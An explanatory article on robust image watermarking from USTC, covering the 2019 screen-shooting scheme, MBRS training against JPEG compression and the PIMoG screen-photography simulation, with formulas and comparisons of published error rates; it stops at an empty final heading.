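# Robust image watermarking at USTC: screen-shooting resilience, MBRS and PIMoG

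## The 2019 scheme for photographed screens

A digital image watermark is a string of bits hidden in a picture as small changes to its pixels. A viewer should not notice the changes, but a program that knows the method should be able to read the bits, even from a damaged copy. Photographers use watermarks to prove that a picture is theirs, and companies can use them to find out who leaked one. At the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), a group around Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu has worked for years on watermarks meant to survive when someone photographs the picture on a screen, which is one of the most severe kinds of damage.

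Chen, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Screen-Cam Robust Image Watermarking with Feature-Based Synchronization*, note that encryption and access control can keep a confidential file from leaving a computer but cannot stop an employee from photographing the monitor. The owner can still try to trace the photo to a screen or user. To make this possible, each screen or user is assigned a different message (the string of bits that the watermark carries), and software embeds it in every image before displaying it. Li, Liao and Wu, in *Screen Shooting Resistant Watermarking with Grayscale Deviation Simulation*, give the example of a leaked photo of a secret document, from which an inspector recovers a 30-bit screen number (1000123122), a user (Bob) and a date.

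### Invisibility, message length and robustness

A watermark designer wants the watermark to be invisible, carry a long message and survive damage, but these aims conflict. *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) explains that a longer message needs larger changes to the image, and that a message that has to survive damage needs redundancy, which uses up space or makes the changes larger still.

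Researchers usually measure invisibility with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the watermarked image with the cover image, meaning the original before anyone added a watermark. For ordinary images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, the formula is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. Higher is closer. At 40 dB the typical pixel value has moved by about 2.5 steps out of 255, and at 30 dB by about 8. PSNR takes no account of where the changes sit, so two images with the same score can look quite different: a change that vanishes in foliage may be plain to see in a clear sky.

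Researchers usually measure robustness by the bit error rate (BER), the share of message bits that the decoder gets wrong. A BER of 50% is no better than random guessing. Some papers instead report bit accuracy, which is 100% minus the BER.

Qin, Li and Wu (2026) illustrate the trade-off between PSNR and BER in *JND-Guided Neural Watermarking with Spatial Transformer Decoding for Screen-Capture Robustness*. They trained several versions of one 127-bit watermarking network and photographed the results from 40 cm. The version with the fewest limits on how it changed the image had a BER of 0.13% and a PSNR of 19.73 dB, which means typical changes of about 26 steps. The version they chose had a BER of 2.86% and a PSNR of 30.94 dB.

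A BER of 1 or 2% sounds harmless, and for leak tracing it may not be. One wrong bit turns one employee's number into another's. If errors strike each bit independently at rate p, the chance that all L bits arrive intact is

(1 − p)^L

so a 100-bit message at 1% BER survives whole only about 37% of the time. (Independence is an assumption. If the errors bunch up in a few bad photos, more messages get through than the formula predicts at the same average BER.)

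An error-correcting code addresses this by adding spare bits so that the reader can repair a limited number of mistakes. For example, Gu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Watermarking of Screen-Photography Based on JND*, encode a 39-bit message as 64 bits and can correct up to four wrong bits. Such codes fail rather suddenly as errors increase. With the code that Zhu and colleagues tried, the full message came back reliably at a BER of up to 5%, but less than a tenth of the time once the BER reached 10%.

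### How the scheme works

*Screen-Shooting Resilient Watermarking*, by Han Fang, Weiming Zhang, Hang Zhou, Hao Cui and Nenghai Yu, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in June 2019. Fang was then a doctoral student at USTC under Yu and Zhang. Fang reports finishing the doctorate in 2021, holding a postdoctoral position at the National University of Singapore (NUS) from October 2021 to December 2025, and now being a professor at USTC. The scheme uses no neural network. The team designed every rule by hand, starting from an analysis of what a camera does to a displayed image.

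That analysis singles out three distortions. The lens bends the picture, which shifts points from their original positions, so the mark is read from the wrong place. Light, including reflections on the glass, washes out detail. Moiré is the pattern of wavy stripes that appears when the camera's pixel grid meets the screen's. The scheme handles the shift in position separately from the damage done by light and moiré, which can wipe out the mark in one part of the image and leave it intact in another.

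The scheme places the watermark around distinctive points in the picture, called keypoints. A standard algorithm for finding them is the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT). It blurs the image by two slightly different amounts and subtracts one result from the other, giving a difference D that is large where a spot stands out from its surroundings. The USTC team defines a keypoint's intensity as the absolute value |D| at that point, and their encoder puts the watermark around the most intense keypoints. Someone with only the photo can rank the keypoints again and, if all goes well, find the same places. Gu and colleagues, who built on the scheme and describe how it works, say ordinary SIFT was unsuitable because it is slow at locating regions and does not allow blind extraction, which means reading the message without the cover image.

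Around each chosen keypoint, the encoder writes the whole message into a small square of the image. It divides the square into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, one block per bit, so in the 64-bit version that Gu and colleagues tested the square is 64 pixels wide. Each block then goes through the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites its 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients, each stating how much of a certain wave pattern the block contains, from flat tone to very fine ripple. The encoder picks two coefficients of middling fineness, C₁ and C₂ (Gu and colleagues use positions (4, 5) and (5, 4) as their example), and adjusts them:

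- for a 0, it makes C₁ larger than C₂;
- for a 1, it makes C₁ smaller than C₂.

The bit is encoded only in which of the two coefficients is larger. The USTC researchers had found that this order tends to survive when a screen is photographed. This is partly because lowering a block's contrast multiplies both coefficients by the same factor, so their order stays the same. A uniform change in brightness affects only the coefficient for the block's average brightness, which the scheme does not use.

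Because each square is small, the encoder can write the same message in non-overlapping squares around several keypoints, so that at least one complete copy should escape the glare and the stripes. Gu and colleagues found room for at least five squares in images with plenty of texture.

### Reading the message from a photo

To extract the message, someone marks the four corners of the image in the photo, and software straightens the perspective and scales the picture back to its original size. The program then finds the most intense keypoints and reads 64 bits around each. Since a keypoint may have shifted slightly, the program also reads from neighbouring positions. Gu and colleagues' version uses all nine positions in a 3 × 3 grid, which gives nine candidate messages per keypoint.

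Most of these candidates are wrong. Some come from keypoints that never carried a copy of the message, others from a position one pixel off or from a damaged square. The program does not have the true message to check them against, so it compares candidates from different keypoints with each other, which is the scheme's cross-validation step. Two good copies of the message will nearly agree, which is unlikely for two wrong candidates. Gu and colleagues' program keeps every pair that differs in no more than a set number of bits, then takes a bit-by-bit majority vote over all the candidates in those pairs.

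The USTC authors backed this step with a hypothesis test, which asks how easily a match could arise by chance. Treat two unrelated 64-bit strings as coin tosses. They will differ in 32 places on average, and the chance that they differ in t places or fewer is

[C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, t)] / 2⁶⁴

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose k places out of 64. For t = 10, a threshold picked purely for illustration, this comes to about one in a hundred million. With 50 keypoints and nine candidates each, the program makes roughly 99,000 comparisons between different keypoints, so it would expect a false match about once in a thousand photos. Blocks from a real image are not fair coins, and candidates read one pixel apart are not independent, so the true rate will differ, but the margin is wide.

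The last component, keypoint editing, is meant to reduce the number of comparisons. During embedding, the encoder raises the intensity of the chosen keypoints so that they stand out more in the photo. The correct locations then rank near the top, and the program can stop sooner. If ten keypoints are enough instead of 50, the number of comparisons falls from 99,000 to fewer than 4,000. Fang and colleagues report that the editing greatly improved speed and accuracy.

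### What later tests measured

Two later groups compared the scheme with their own methods, and their figures do not agree. Qin and colleagues list it with a 64-bit message and a PSNR of 42.30 dB. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured a PSNR of 35.67 dB and much higher error rates at most distances in *RoPaSS*, a paper from USTC, NUS and Jinan University that Zhang also co-wrote.

| Distance from screen | BER in Qin and colleagues | BER in Ma and colleagues |
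| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 cm | no figure | 4.30% |
| 30 cm | too high to correct (30–39 cm) | 5.86% |
| 40 cm | 0.78% (40–49 cm) | 6.44% |
| 50 cm | 1.08% (50–59 cm) | 10.94% |
| 60 cm | 2.64% (60–69 cm) | 16.60% |

If a code can correct four wrong bits out of 64 and errors are independent, about 97% of messages arrive intact at a BER of 2.64%, compared with about 1% at 16.60%. The lower PSNR in the second test makes the gap between the two error rates more surprising, because larger changes to the image should be easier to read. Different phones, monitors and image sizes may explain much of the gap. The two groups' results are closer for photos taken at an angle. Qin and colleagues report BERs of 1.08% to 5.95% at angles of up to 55°, and Ma and colleagues report about 4% to 6% at up to 40°.

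They also disagree about close range. Qin and colleagues write that the scheme fails on photographed screens because moiré upsets the SIFT keypoints. Their own figures fit this at 30–39 cm, where the scheme failed, but contradict it from 40 cm outwards. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that SIFT detected keypoints well on screens photographed from far away but badly from close up, and they also blamed moiré. Yet Ma and colleagues got their best result at 20 cm. Moiré depends on how the pixel grids of the phone and monitor line up, so a distance that ruins the reading for one pair may be harmless for another. BERs measured at different distances with a single pair are therefore weak evidence of how the scheme will perform with other devices.

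The scheme's other limits are less disputed. Gu and colleagues point out that a person has to mark the four corners of the image by hand, which is workable for one investigation but not for checking photos in bulk. They add that images with little texture lack stable keypoints, and that the changes are easy to see in black-and-white images. Their improved version still needs the corners marked, and it visibly alters pages of text, a drawback for a tool meant to protect office documents. Chen and colleagues object that whoever extracts the watermark must know the image's original size, and that the scheme fails if someone rotated or rescaled the image on the screen before taking the photo. It also fails when the photo captures only part of the image. When Ma and colleagues tested such photos, the older methods that need the whole image, including this one, scored below 53% bit accuracy, which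 is close to guessing.

### The turn to neural networks

Zhu and colleagues, then at Stanford University, had already taken a different approach with their HiDDeN system by the time the 2019 scheme appeared in print. By their account, HiDDeN was the first robust watermarking system trained end to end as neural networks. Most later work in the field uses some form of its basic three-part design.

The encoder is a network that takes a cover image and a message and produces a watermarked image. The noise layer damages that image, as the real world would. The decoder is a second network, which sees only the damaged image and tries to read the message. Training runs many images and random messages through this chain and adjusts encoder and decoder together to reduce a sum of penalties. In HiDDeN's watermarking experiments the sum was

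message error + 0.7 × image error + 0.001 × detectability

Message error is the mean squared difference between the bits sent and the bits read, and image error is the mean squared difference between the cover image and the watermarked one. The detectability term comes from a third network, the adversary, which trains at the same time to distinguish watermarked images from untouched ones. Without the adversary, the images had visible artifacts. The encoder learns a pattern that the decoder can still read after the damage, without anyone specifying which coefficients to change. To handle a new kind of damage, one changes the noise layer and trains again.

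For this to work, the noise layer should be differentiable, so that a useful error signal can pass back through it to the encoder. Real JPEG compression isn't differentiable because it rounds numbers, so Zhu and colleagues trained on smooth approximations of it.

Their tests show how much accuracy depends on the noise layer. They hid 30 bits in images of 128 × 128 pixels. A model trained without any damage fell to 50% bit accuracy, no better than guessing, on cropped images and on JPEG files. Training against simulated JPEG damage raised the accuracy on real JPEG files to 85%. That is a large gain but still too low for tracing anyone, because with independent errors fewer than 1% of 30-bit messages would arrive intact. A single model trained on all the distortions in turn did nearly as well in most cases as models trained on one distortion each, with 94% against 97% when most of the watermarked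 pixels were replaced with the original ones. The distortions did not include photographing a screen, which is harder to simulate convincingly. The USTC group took up that problem in PIMoG.

Before that, the USTC group combined a hand-designed encoder with a neural decoder in *Deep Template-Based Watermarking* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The encoder adds two sets of fixed patterns to the image, one for the message and another for finding its location. The patterns exploit weaknesses of human eyesight, such as its insensitivity to certain colour components. The decoder uses two neural networks in sequence, the first to bring out the faint pattern and the second to classify it as bits.

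In Qin and colleagues' comparison, the learned reader, with 64 bits and a PSNR of 39.73 dB, did not clearly outperform the 2019 scheme. Its bit error rate (BER) was about 12% at 50 to 69 cm, compared with 1% to 3% for the older scheme. It did better at 30 to 39 cm, with a BER of 4.81%, and after a 45% crop, with a BER of 0.31%. The older scheme had too many errors to correct in both cases. The patterns stayed as their designers had drawn them because no error signal from the decoder reached the embedding side.

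## MBRS, 2021: training a watermark to survive JPEG compression

Almost any picture posted online goes through JPEG compression, which blocks the error signal that HiDDeN's encoder needs in training. According to *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a paper on protecting personal photos from deepfake generators, every major social-media platform compresses images at a quality factor between 50 and 95 before anyone can download them. The quality factor, Q, is JPEG's compression setting, and a lower setting discards more detail.

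In *MBRS*, Jia, Fang and Zhang (2021), all at USTC, got around the problem by switching the noise layer at random during training. The name stands for "mini-batch of real and simulated JPEG compression". At Q = 50, their network decoded fewer than 0.01% of bits incorrectly, compared with 15% for HiDDeN.

### Why JPEG blocks training

JPEG software separates a picture into brightness and colour, cuts it into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and turns each block into DCT coefficients, the same kind of numbers that the 2019 scheme adjusts. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Software that opens the file multiplies that whole number by the step again. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 37 gives 2.31, which rounds to 2 and comes back as 32. Every other coefficient between 24 and 40 also comes back as 32.

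Training adjusts each weight in the network using the gradient, which measures how much the error would change if that weight moved very slightly. If the encoder nudges a coefficient from 37 to 37.01, the decompressed picture and the message error stay exactly the same, so the gradient is zero. The output changes only at the edges of the rounding interval, near 24 and 40, where it jumps and so has no usable slope.

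The decoder comes after the compression, so it can still learn. The encoder gets no feedback on whether the decoder could read the message, but it still gets the image error, because the comparison between the watermarked image and the cover image bypasses the noise layer. Jia and colleagues point out that training only through real JPEG therefore pushes the encoder to leave the image unchanged, and it may never embed a message.

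### Two earlier remedies

One of HiDDeN's smooth imitations of JPEG, called JPEG-Mask, keeps the coarsest coefficients of each block, a 5 × 5 corner for brightness and a 3 × 3 corner for each of the two colour channels, and sets the others to zero. There is no rounding, so gradients pass through. Another imitation, JPEG-SS, comes from work by Richard Shin and Dawn Song on a different problem. It keeps the division by step sizes but replaces the rounding with a curve:

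q(x) = x³ if |x| < 0.5, and q(x) = x otherwise

This pushes small values towards zero, much as rounding does, but leaves a slope for training to follow.

The networks overfit to the imitation of JPEG. JPEG-Mask leaves the coarse coefficients untouched, so a faint signal there survives in training, but real JPEG may round it away. Jia and colleagues add that once the message error under the imitation is close to zero, the network has nothing left to learn from, even if it does badly on real files.

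Liu and colleagues tried two-stage training in 2019. They first trained the encoder and decoder together without any distortion, then froze the encoder and trained the decoder alone on real JPEG files. No gradient has to pass through the compression step, so the method can use any kind of distortion. But the encoder never learns from compression, so it may put the message where JPEG destroys it.

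In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) froze a 64-bit encoder that had been trained without distortions, then trained decoders on different distortions. Training on slight blur cut the BER under that blur from 1.64% to 0.01%, but training on real JPEG at Q = 75 to 95 raised the BER at Q = 75 from 28.79% to 39.53%. They attribute the increase to compression removing information that no decoder can recover, though they tested only one decoder architecture.

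### How MBRS works

A mini-batch is the small group of images, 16 in this case, that a network processes before each adjustment of its weights. For every mini-batch, MBRS draws one of three noise layers at random:

- real JPEG at Q = 50, so that the decoder learns to read genuinely compressed files;
- JPEG-Mask, so that a gradient about compression reaches the encoder;
- no noise, so that the decoder can still read undamaged images.

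Real JPEG batches still give the encoder a zero gradient for the message. Jia and colleagues argue that the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, makes up for this. They used Adam, which follows a running average of recent gradients. With Adam's default settings, nine tenths of that average carries over from one batch to the next, so the encoder keeps moving in roughly the direction set by previous batches. If the three choices are equally likely, the chance that three batches in a row are all real JPEG is 1 in 27, and even then about 73% of the earlier average remains. Two-stage training can't compensate in this way because it changes the noise layer only once.

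The network follows HiDDeN's design, with two main additions. A message processor arranges the bits in a small square and enlarges it to the size of the image, doubling its height and width at each step. A 64-bit message for a 128 × 128 pixel image starts as an 8 × 8 grid, so each bit ends up with a patch of about 16 × 16 pixels. The second addition is squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which average each of the network's internal feature maps to a single number, then use these numbers to set how much each map is amplified or suppressed. Since JPEG mostly removes fine detail, the team hoped the blocks would help the network rely on features that survive compression. Their experiments do not test the blocks separately.

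Training minimises the sum of the same three penalties as in HiDDeN, with different weights:

1 × image error + 10 × message error + 0.0001 × detectability

### The strength factor

After training, a user can still choose how strongly to apply the watermark. The software subtracts the cover image from the encoder's output, multiplies the difference by a strength factor S and adds it back to the cover image:

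final image = cover image + S × (encoder's output − cover image)

Changing the strength S requires no retraining, and the decoder does not need to know its value. Multiplying every change to the image by S multiplies the mean squared error by S², so the PSNR changes by −20 log₁₀ S dB. Doubling the strength therefore lowers the PSNR by 6.02 dB, the same drop that Jia and colleagues measured, from 42.04 to 36.02 dB.

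| S | PSNR | BER at Q = 50 | BER at Q = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 46.48 dB | 11.81% | 40.74% |
| 1.0 | 42.04 dB | 1.35% | 33.17% |
| 1.4 | 39.12 dB | 0.036% | 26.19% |
| 2.0 | 36.02 dB | 0.00024% | 18.26% |

At Q = 50, giving up those 6 dB lowers the BER from 1.35% to 0.00024%. If errors are independent, the share of 64-bit messages that survive intact would rise from about 42% to practically all of them. At Q = 10, where compression visibly ruins the picture, no reasonable watermark strength makes the message recoverable.

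The table also shows that a BER for MBRS is hard to interpret without the corresponding PSNR. A 3 dB change in PSNR, which few viewers would notice at this level, can change the error rate by a factor of 100.

### Results under JPEG

The team trained on 10,000 images from ImageNet and tested on 5,000 from COCO, two large public photo collections, using ordinary JPEG software for the tests. With 64 bits in 128 × 128 pixels and a PSNR of 36.49 dB, the BER at Q = 50 was 0.0092%, low enough for more than 99% of messages to have no wrong bits. A version with 625 bits in 400 × 400 pixels had a lower BER, 0.0012%, and a higher PSNR, 39.32 dB.

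Jia and colleagues compared the 64-bit result with published BERs of 15% for HiDDeN and 22.3% for two-stage training. They quoted these figures because they could not reproduce them. The comparison is loose. Both older systems carried only 30 bits, which should have made their task easier. HiDDeN's PSNR of 30.09 dB covers only the brightness channel, while the figure for MBRS covers all three colour channels, so it is unclear exactly how much more visible HiDDeN's watermark was. The networks also differ, so some of the gain might come from the new architecture rather than the training method.

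Their own rerun is more informative. They trained their network by four methods and adjusted S so that each version had a PSNR of about 40 dB:

| Training method | BER at Q = 90 | BER at Q = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated JPEG only | 36.08% | 38.11% |
| Two stages: no noise, then real JPEG for the decoder | 14.20% | 33.72% |
| Two stages: simulated JPEG, then real JPEG for the decoder | 5.51% | 15.94% |
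| MBRS | 0.00% | 0.081% |

The architecture is the same throughout, so the training method must account for the gap. The version trained on simulated JPEG does much worse here than HiDDeN did with the same simulation. Much of that difference could be because 40 dB allows far smaller changes to the image than 30 dB, so it may not mean that the comparison favored the team's own method.

An independent test agrees on the weakness of the older methods. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *END^2*, whose second author also worked on MBRS, trained several systems against JPEG and compared them at 38 dB. Two-stage training read 74.58% of bits correctly at Q = 50, a BER of about 25%. A model that had trained on a mixture of distortions, simulated JPEG among them, managed only 69.02% on real files. (With a shared author, "independent" is perhaps generous. The first author and most of the others came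 from different institutions.)

### How much the simulation contributes

Jia and colleagues say that each of the three noise layers serves a different purpose, and that the simulation gives the encoder information about compression. An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, casts doubt on this. They trained the network with different combinations of layers and tested it at Q = 50, in most cases at about 37.8 dB.

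| Noise layers in training | BER at Q = 50 |
| --- | --- |
| JPEG-Mask | 35.65% |
| JPEG-Mask, no noise | 36.18% |
| JPEG-Mask, real JPEG | 0.0991% |
| Real JPEG, no noise | 0.0084% |
| All three | 0.0040% |

Training on real JPEG and undamaged images is enough. Adding simulated JPEG halves the error rate, but this only raises the chance that a 64-bit message arrives intact from about 99.5% to 99.7%. Removing the batches of undamaged images does more harm than removing the simulated JPEG.

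The "real JPEG, no noise" version and two-stage training use the same two kinds of batch. The first alternates between them at random and reaches a bit error rate of 0.0084%, while the second switches once and stays at 33.72%. The difference of about 2 dB between the two experiments cannot explain that gap, so the alternation matters far more than the simulated JPEG.

According to Sun and colleagues, the encoder in MBRS can learn from a robust decoder without any gradient passing through the distortion. In the real JPEG batches, the decoder comes to rely on features that survive compression. In the noise-free batches, the error signal passes back through this same decoder, and the encoder learns to write those features. Two-stage training prevents this by freezing the encoder too early. Bistroń and Piotrowski write that in MBRS the gradient reaches the encoder only along the simulated path,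 but noise-free batches pass one too.

Sun and colleagues built a system on this idea. Their encoder receives its message gradient only from a decoder that reads undamaged images. A second decoder trains on damaged images, and the two decoders learn to produce similar internal features. After training against real JPEG at Q = 50, the system read 99.95% of bits correctly. The encoder's watermark patterns also changed with the type of damage, even though no gradient had passed through the damage.

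Another way to avoid simulation is to run real JPEG when computing the error and ignore the compression when computing the gradient. *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021) calls one version of this method, known as Forward ASL, elegant and credits it with the best robustness to JPEG at the time. Sun and colleagues measured 99.76% for it at Q = 50. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) describes a watermark trained the same way, with real JPEG at Q = 50 to 90 and a "straight-through" gradient.

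The simulation may still be useful for compression harsher than any in training. When Jia and colleagues replaced JPEG-Mask with JPEG-SS and kept everything else the same, the BER at Q = 30 fell from 4.13% to 0.33%. They preferred JPEG-Mask anyway because it did slightly better at Q = 70 and above, and they argued that people rarely compress below Q = 50.

### Cropping and other damage

The results so far come from networks trained against JPEG alone. In a second experiment, the team also trained against Gaussian blur and cropping. The BER at Q = 50 rose from 0.0092% to 4.14%, even though the test was run at 33.5 dB, which permits larger changes to the image than the JPEG-only network made. At that rate, only about 7% of 64-bit messages arrive intact without error correction.

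This version had trained on real JPEG at Q = 10 instead of 50, which can explain only a small part of the increase. In a separate test at 39 dB, the same change raised the BER at Q = 50 from 0.027% to 0.19%. Most of the increase probably comes from training one network to withstand several distortions at once.

MBRS performed very poorly under cropping, with a BER of 45.86% when 3.5% of the picture remained. The message processor places each bit in its own patch, so removing a patch removes its bit. If the decoder reads every bit inside the remaining 3.5% and guesses the rest, it should get about 48% wrong. A milder test, cropout, keeps the watermark in 30% of the picture and restores the cover image everywhere else. The same reasoning predicts a BER of 35%, and the measured BER was 32.86%. Both results are a little better than predicted, presumably because each bit's signal spills somewhat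 into neighbouring patches.

To fix this, the team added a diffusion block, a fully connected layer at the start of the message processor that mixes all the bits before arranging them in a grid. Each patch then carries some information about every bit, and a matching layer in the decoder undoes the mixing. The failure disappeared in the new version, with BER falling to 4.15% under cropping and 0.0027% under cropout. This version also carried only 30 bits and used a different training mix, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the block alone. JPEG errors stayed high, at 4.48%, even though this version was trained at Q = 50.

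When also trained on a mixture of distortions, HiDDeN and two-stage training had reported BERs of 37% and 23.8% under JPEG, and 12% and 11% under cropping. MBRS still clearly outperformed both.

### Measurements from 2026

Wu, Qian and colleagues included the public MBRS model, which hides 256 bits in 256 × 256 pixels, in a comparison in *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* (July 2026). They tested it on 100 images from each of three collections, at a PSNR of 42 to 43 dB. The figures are bit accuracies.

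| Damage | Mirflickr | COCO | BOSSBase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| JPEG, Q = 50 | 99.36% | 99.62% | 99.87% |
| Dropout (scattered pixels revert to the cover image) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Cropout | 94.22% | 93.96% | 94.42% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.12% | 79.57% | 78.99% |
| Gaussian filter (blur) | 55.47% | 100.0% | 99.30% |
| Crop | 49.78% | 49.61% | 49.24% |
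| Scaling to half size | 49.93% | 50.36% | 50.18% |

MBRS is near perfect under JPEG and dropout but no better than chance under cropping and scaling. Even at 99.36% bit accuracy, only about one 256-bit message in five would arrive without error, so a practical system would still need an error-correcting code. The cropout result again fits the patch layout. If a tenth of the watermark is gone and the decoder guesses those bits, accuracy should be 95%.

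The blur column does not make sense. Under the same blur, the same model recovers nearly all of the watermark in two image collections and almost none of it in Mirflickr, and no other method in the comparison shows this pattern. An error in the test or the table seems more likely than something peculiar about Mirflickr's photos.

Results for scaling also conflict. Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard (2026), in *Beyond Bit Matching*, shrank images to 0.4 of their size and measured 99.9% accuracy for a 64-bit MBRS model. They list the operation as "downscale and resize", so they probably enlarged the images again before decoding, which returns each patch to its original position. If Wu and colleagues did not, the decoder would have read each bit from the wrong place. Loss of position certainly defeats MBRS in other tests in the November study. Its accuracy averaged 49.9% across 30 geometric changes,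 including mirror images, small rotations and shifts of perspective, and a rotation of just 5° reduced it to chance. The same model read every bit correctly after JPEG compression at Q = 50.

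## PIMoG, 2022, and later simulations of a photographed screen

MBRS trains on real JPEG files, which software can produce in large numbers. Photographing a screen takes a person with a phone several seconds per image, so networks designed to withstand photography usually train on simulated photographs. Matthew Tancik, Ben Mildenhall and Ren Ng built an influential simulation for StegaStamp (2020), a watermark for printed and displayed photos. Its noise layer tilts the image, blurs it to mimic camera shake or poor focus, alters the colours, adds random noise and finally applies a differentiable approximation of JPEG. As Wu, Liao and colleagues note in *Sim-to-Real* (2025), every training image goes through all of these steps, whereas MBRS switches between noise layers from one mini-batch to the next.

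Fang, Zhaoyang Jia, Zehua Ma, Ee-Chien Chang and Weiming Zhang published *PIMoG*, a joint work of USTC and NUS, at ACM Multimedia in 2022. They argued that a noise layer needs to include only the distortions that matter most, not the whole process of photographing a screen. Li and colleagues add that this shorter list of distortions makes the network easier to train.

### The four distortions

The name stands for perspective, illumination, moiré and Gaussian noise. The first three are close to the distortions that the 2019 analysis singled out.

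A camera that does not face the screen squarely turns the rectangular picture into a lopsided four-sided shape. The transformation behind this, called a homography, sends the point (x, y) to

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The perspective transform has eight unknowns, and Ma and colleagues explain that the old and new positions of the four corners are enough to solve for them. A simulation can therefore move the corners by random amounts and calculate where every other point goes. Software straightens a real photo before decoding, but the decoder still has to tolerate small errors in locating the corners.

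Illumination makes the photo brighter or darker than the file. Wu, Liao and colleagues, who use the same four kinds of distortion in a later system, *NiMark* (2026), simulate it by adding one random number to every pixel:

I′ = I + b, with b between 0.5 and 0.7

This is cruder than a real reflection, which brightens one part of the picture more than another.

For moiré, they superimpose cosine waves at random orientations. The reason this works is a rule of trigonometry. If one grid has f₁ lines per millimetre and another has f₂, multiplying the two wave patterns gives

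cos(2πf₁x) · cos(2πf₂x) = ½ cos(2π(f₁ − f₂)x) + ½ cos(2π(f₁ + f₂)x)

The first term on the right represents broad stripes that are in neither grid. Suppose the image of the screen on the camera sensor has 1,000 pixel rows per millimetre, and the sensor has 990. The stripes then number 10 per millimetre. Moving the phone back by 1% increases the screen's rows to 1,010 per millimetre, which doubles the number of stripes. A small change in distance can therefore make a reading succeed or fail.

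Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number from a bell curve to each pixel, approximates the remaining distortions. All four steps are smooth calculations, so the error signal can pass back through them to the encoder.

### Where the changes go

PIMoG also changes how training measures image error. The usual mean squared error penalises changes of the same size equally across the picture. Fang and colleagues added two weighted versions that use a mask to set the penalty for each pixel. The gradient mask is meant to improve robustness and uses the training gradients, which indicate how strongly each pixel affects whether the message is read correctly. The edge mask is meant to improve invisibility and uses the outlines of objects in the picture.

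Li and colleagues measured the effect of an edge-based penalty in their own system. They calculated how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, scaled the result to between 0 and 1, and subtracted it from 1, so that a change in a clear sky receives almost the full penalty and a change on a sharp outline receives almost none. The penalty raised the PSNR from 30.33 to 34.17 dB. It also lowered bit accuracy from 99.4% to 98.7% for photos taken from straight ahead and from 90.6% to 86.9% at 60°, so an edge-based penalty can evidently reduce robustness somewhat, at least at steep angles.

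### PIMoG's results and later retests

Fang and colleagues reported more than 97% bit accuracy in different shooting conditions, at least 5% better than earlier methods. The public model hides 30 bits in 128 × 128 pixels, according to ISP RAS's *Source code for wibench.algorithms.pimog.wrapper*, part of a Russian benchmarking tool. If errors are independent, 97% bit accuracy means that all 30 bits are recovered correctly only about 40% of the time. A deployed system would therefore need an error-correcting code, which would use some of the 30 bits.

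Several later papers retested PIMoG. Not all of these tests are independent: Ma, Fang and Zhang wrote *RoPaSS* with others, and Fang also co-wrote *Sim-to-Real* and *NiMark*. The most favourable figures come from *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026), where it read 98.4% to 100% of bits correctly at 20 to 40 cm and at angles of 20° to 40°. Converted to bit error rates, the retests look like this:

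| Test | From straight ahead | At an angle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking*, 30 cm | 1.6% | 0.1% at 30° |
| Ma and colleagues, 30 cm | 2.1% | 2.1–4.2% at 30° |
| *Sim-to-Real*, 30 cm | 3.3% | 4.7–9.3% at 40° |
| *NiMark*, 30 cm | 6.9% | 8.3% at 30° |
| Li and colleagues, 100 cm | 7.2% | 19.5% at 30° |

At 30 cm, the chance of recovering a 30-bit message intact ranges from about 62% in the best result to 12% in the worst. Differences between devices cannot explain the whole gap. *Sim-to-Real* and *NiMark* share a first author and used the same phone model, laptop model and distance, yet one error rate was double the other. Watermark strength, room light or the choice of pictures could each be responsible. The results in *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking* meet the original claim of more than 97% accuracy at every distance and angle tested. Ma and colleagues, who followed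 PIMoG's test settings, measured 97.9% at 20 and 30 cm but only 94.2% at 60 cm.

The ranking of PIMoG and StegaStamp also varies between tests. PIMoG had fewer errors in Ma and colleagues' test and in *Sim-to-Real*, while StegaStamp had fewer in the other three. In *NiMark*, StegaStamp misread only 1.13% of bits at 30 cm, but its watermark was considerably easier to see, with a PSNR of 33.07 dB against PIMoG's 36.06 dB.

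### Viewing angle and SSDS

PIMoG leaves out grayscale deviation, Li and colleagues' term for how bright areas darken and the picture turns greyish when an older LCD monitor is viewed from the side. The effect is present even in a photo taken from straight ahead, because the corners of the screen are still at an angle to the camera. Their noise layer, screen-shooting distortion simulation (SSDS), calculates the viewing angle for each pixel and uses it to adjust that pixel's brightness. SSDS also simulates blur, noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression, so it is closer to StegaStamp's long chain of distortions than to PIMoG.

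For sideways angles, with brightness g running from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the constants they give as an example, their formula simplifies to

observed brightness = g + (β / 90°)² × (0.4 − g)

where β is the angle. At 60°, white drops to 0.73 and black rises to 0.18. Contrast falls to 56% of its original value, and the small differences that carry the watermark shrink with it.

Li and colleagues photographed 100 images for each condition. In a version of SSDS without the edge penalty, adding grayscale deviation to the training raised accuracy at 60° from 83.2% to 90.6%. PIMoG's accuracy in the same conditions was 62.6%, not far above guessing, but its PSNR was 2 dB higher than that of the finished SSDS system.

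The formula for vertical angles looks less realistic. For a screen viewed straight on, it changes brightness g to ½(1 − cos πg²), which darkens a middle grey from 0.5 to 0.15. SSDS mixes the two formulas in roughly equal parts, so the same grey ends up at about 0.32 even with no tilt. This may be why Wu and colleagues found that SSDS produces images darker than real photos.

### Learning the distortion from photos

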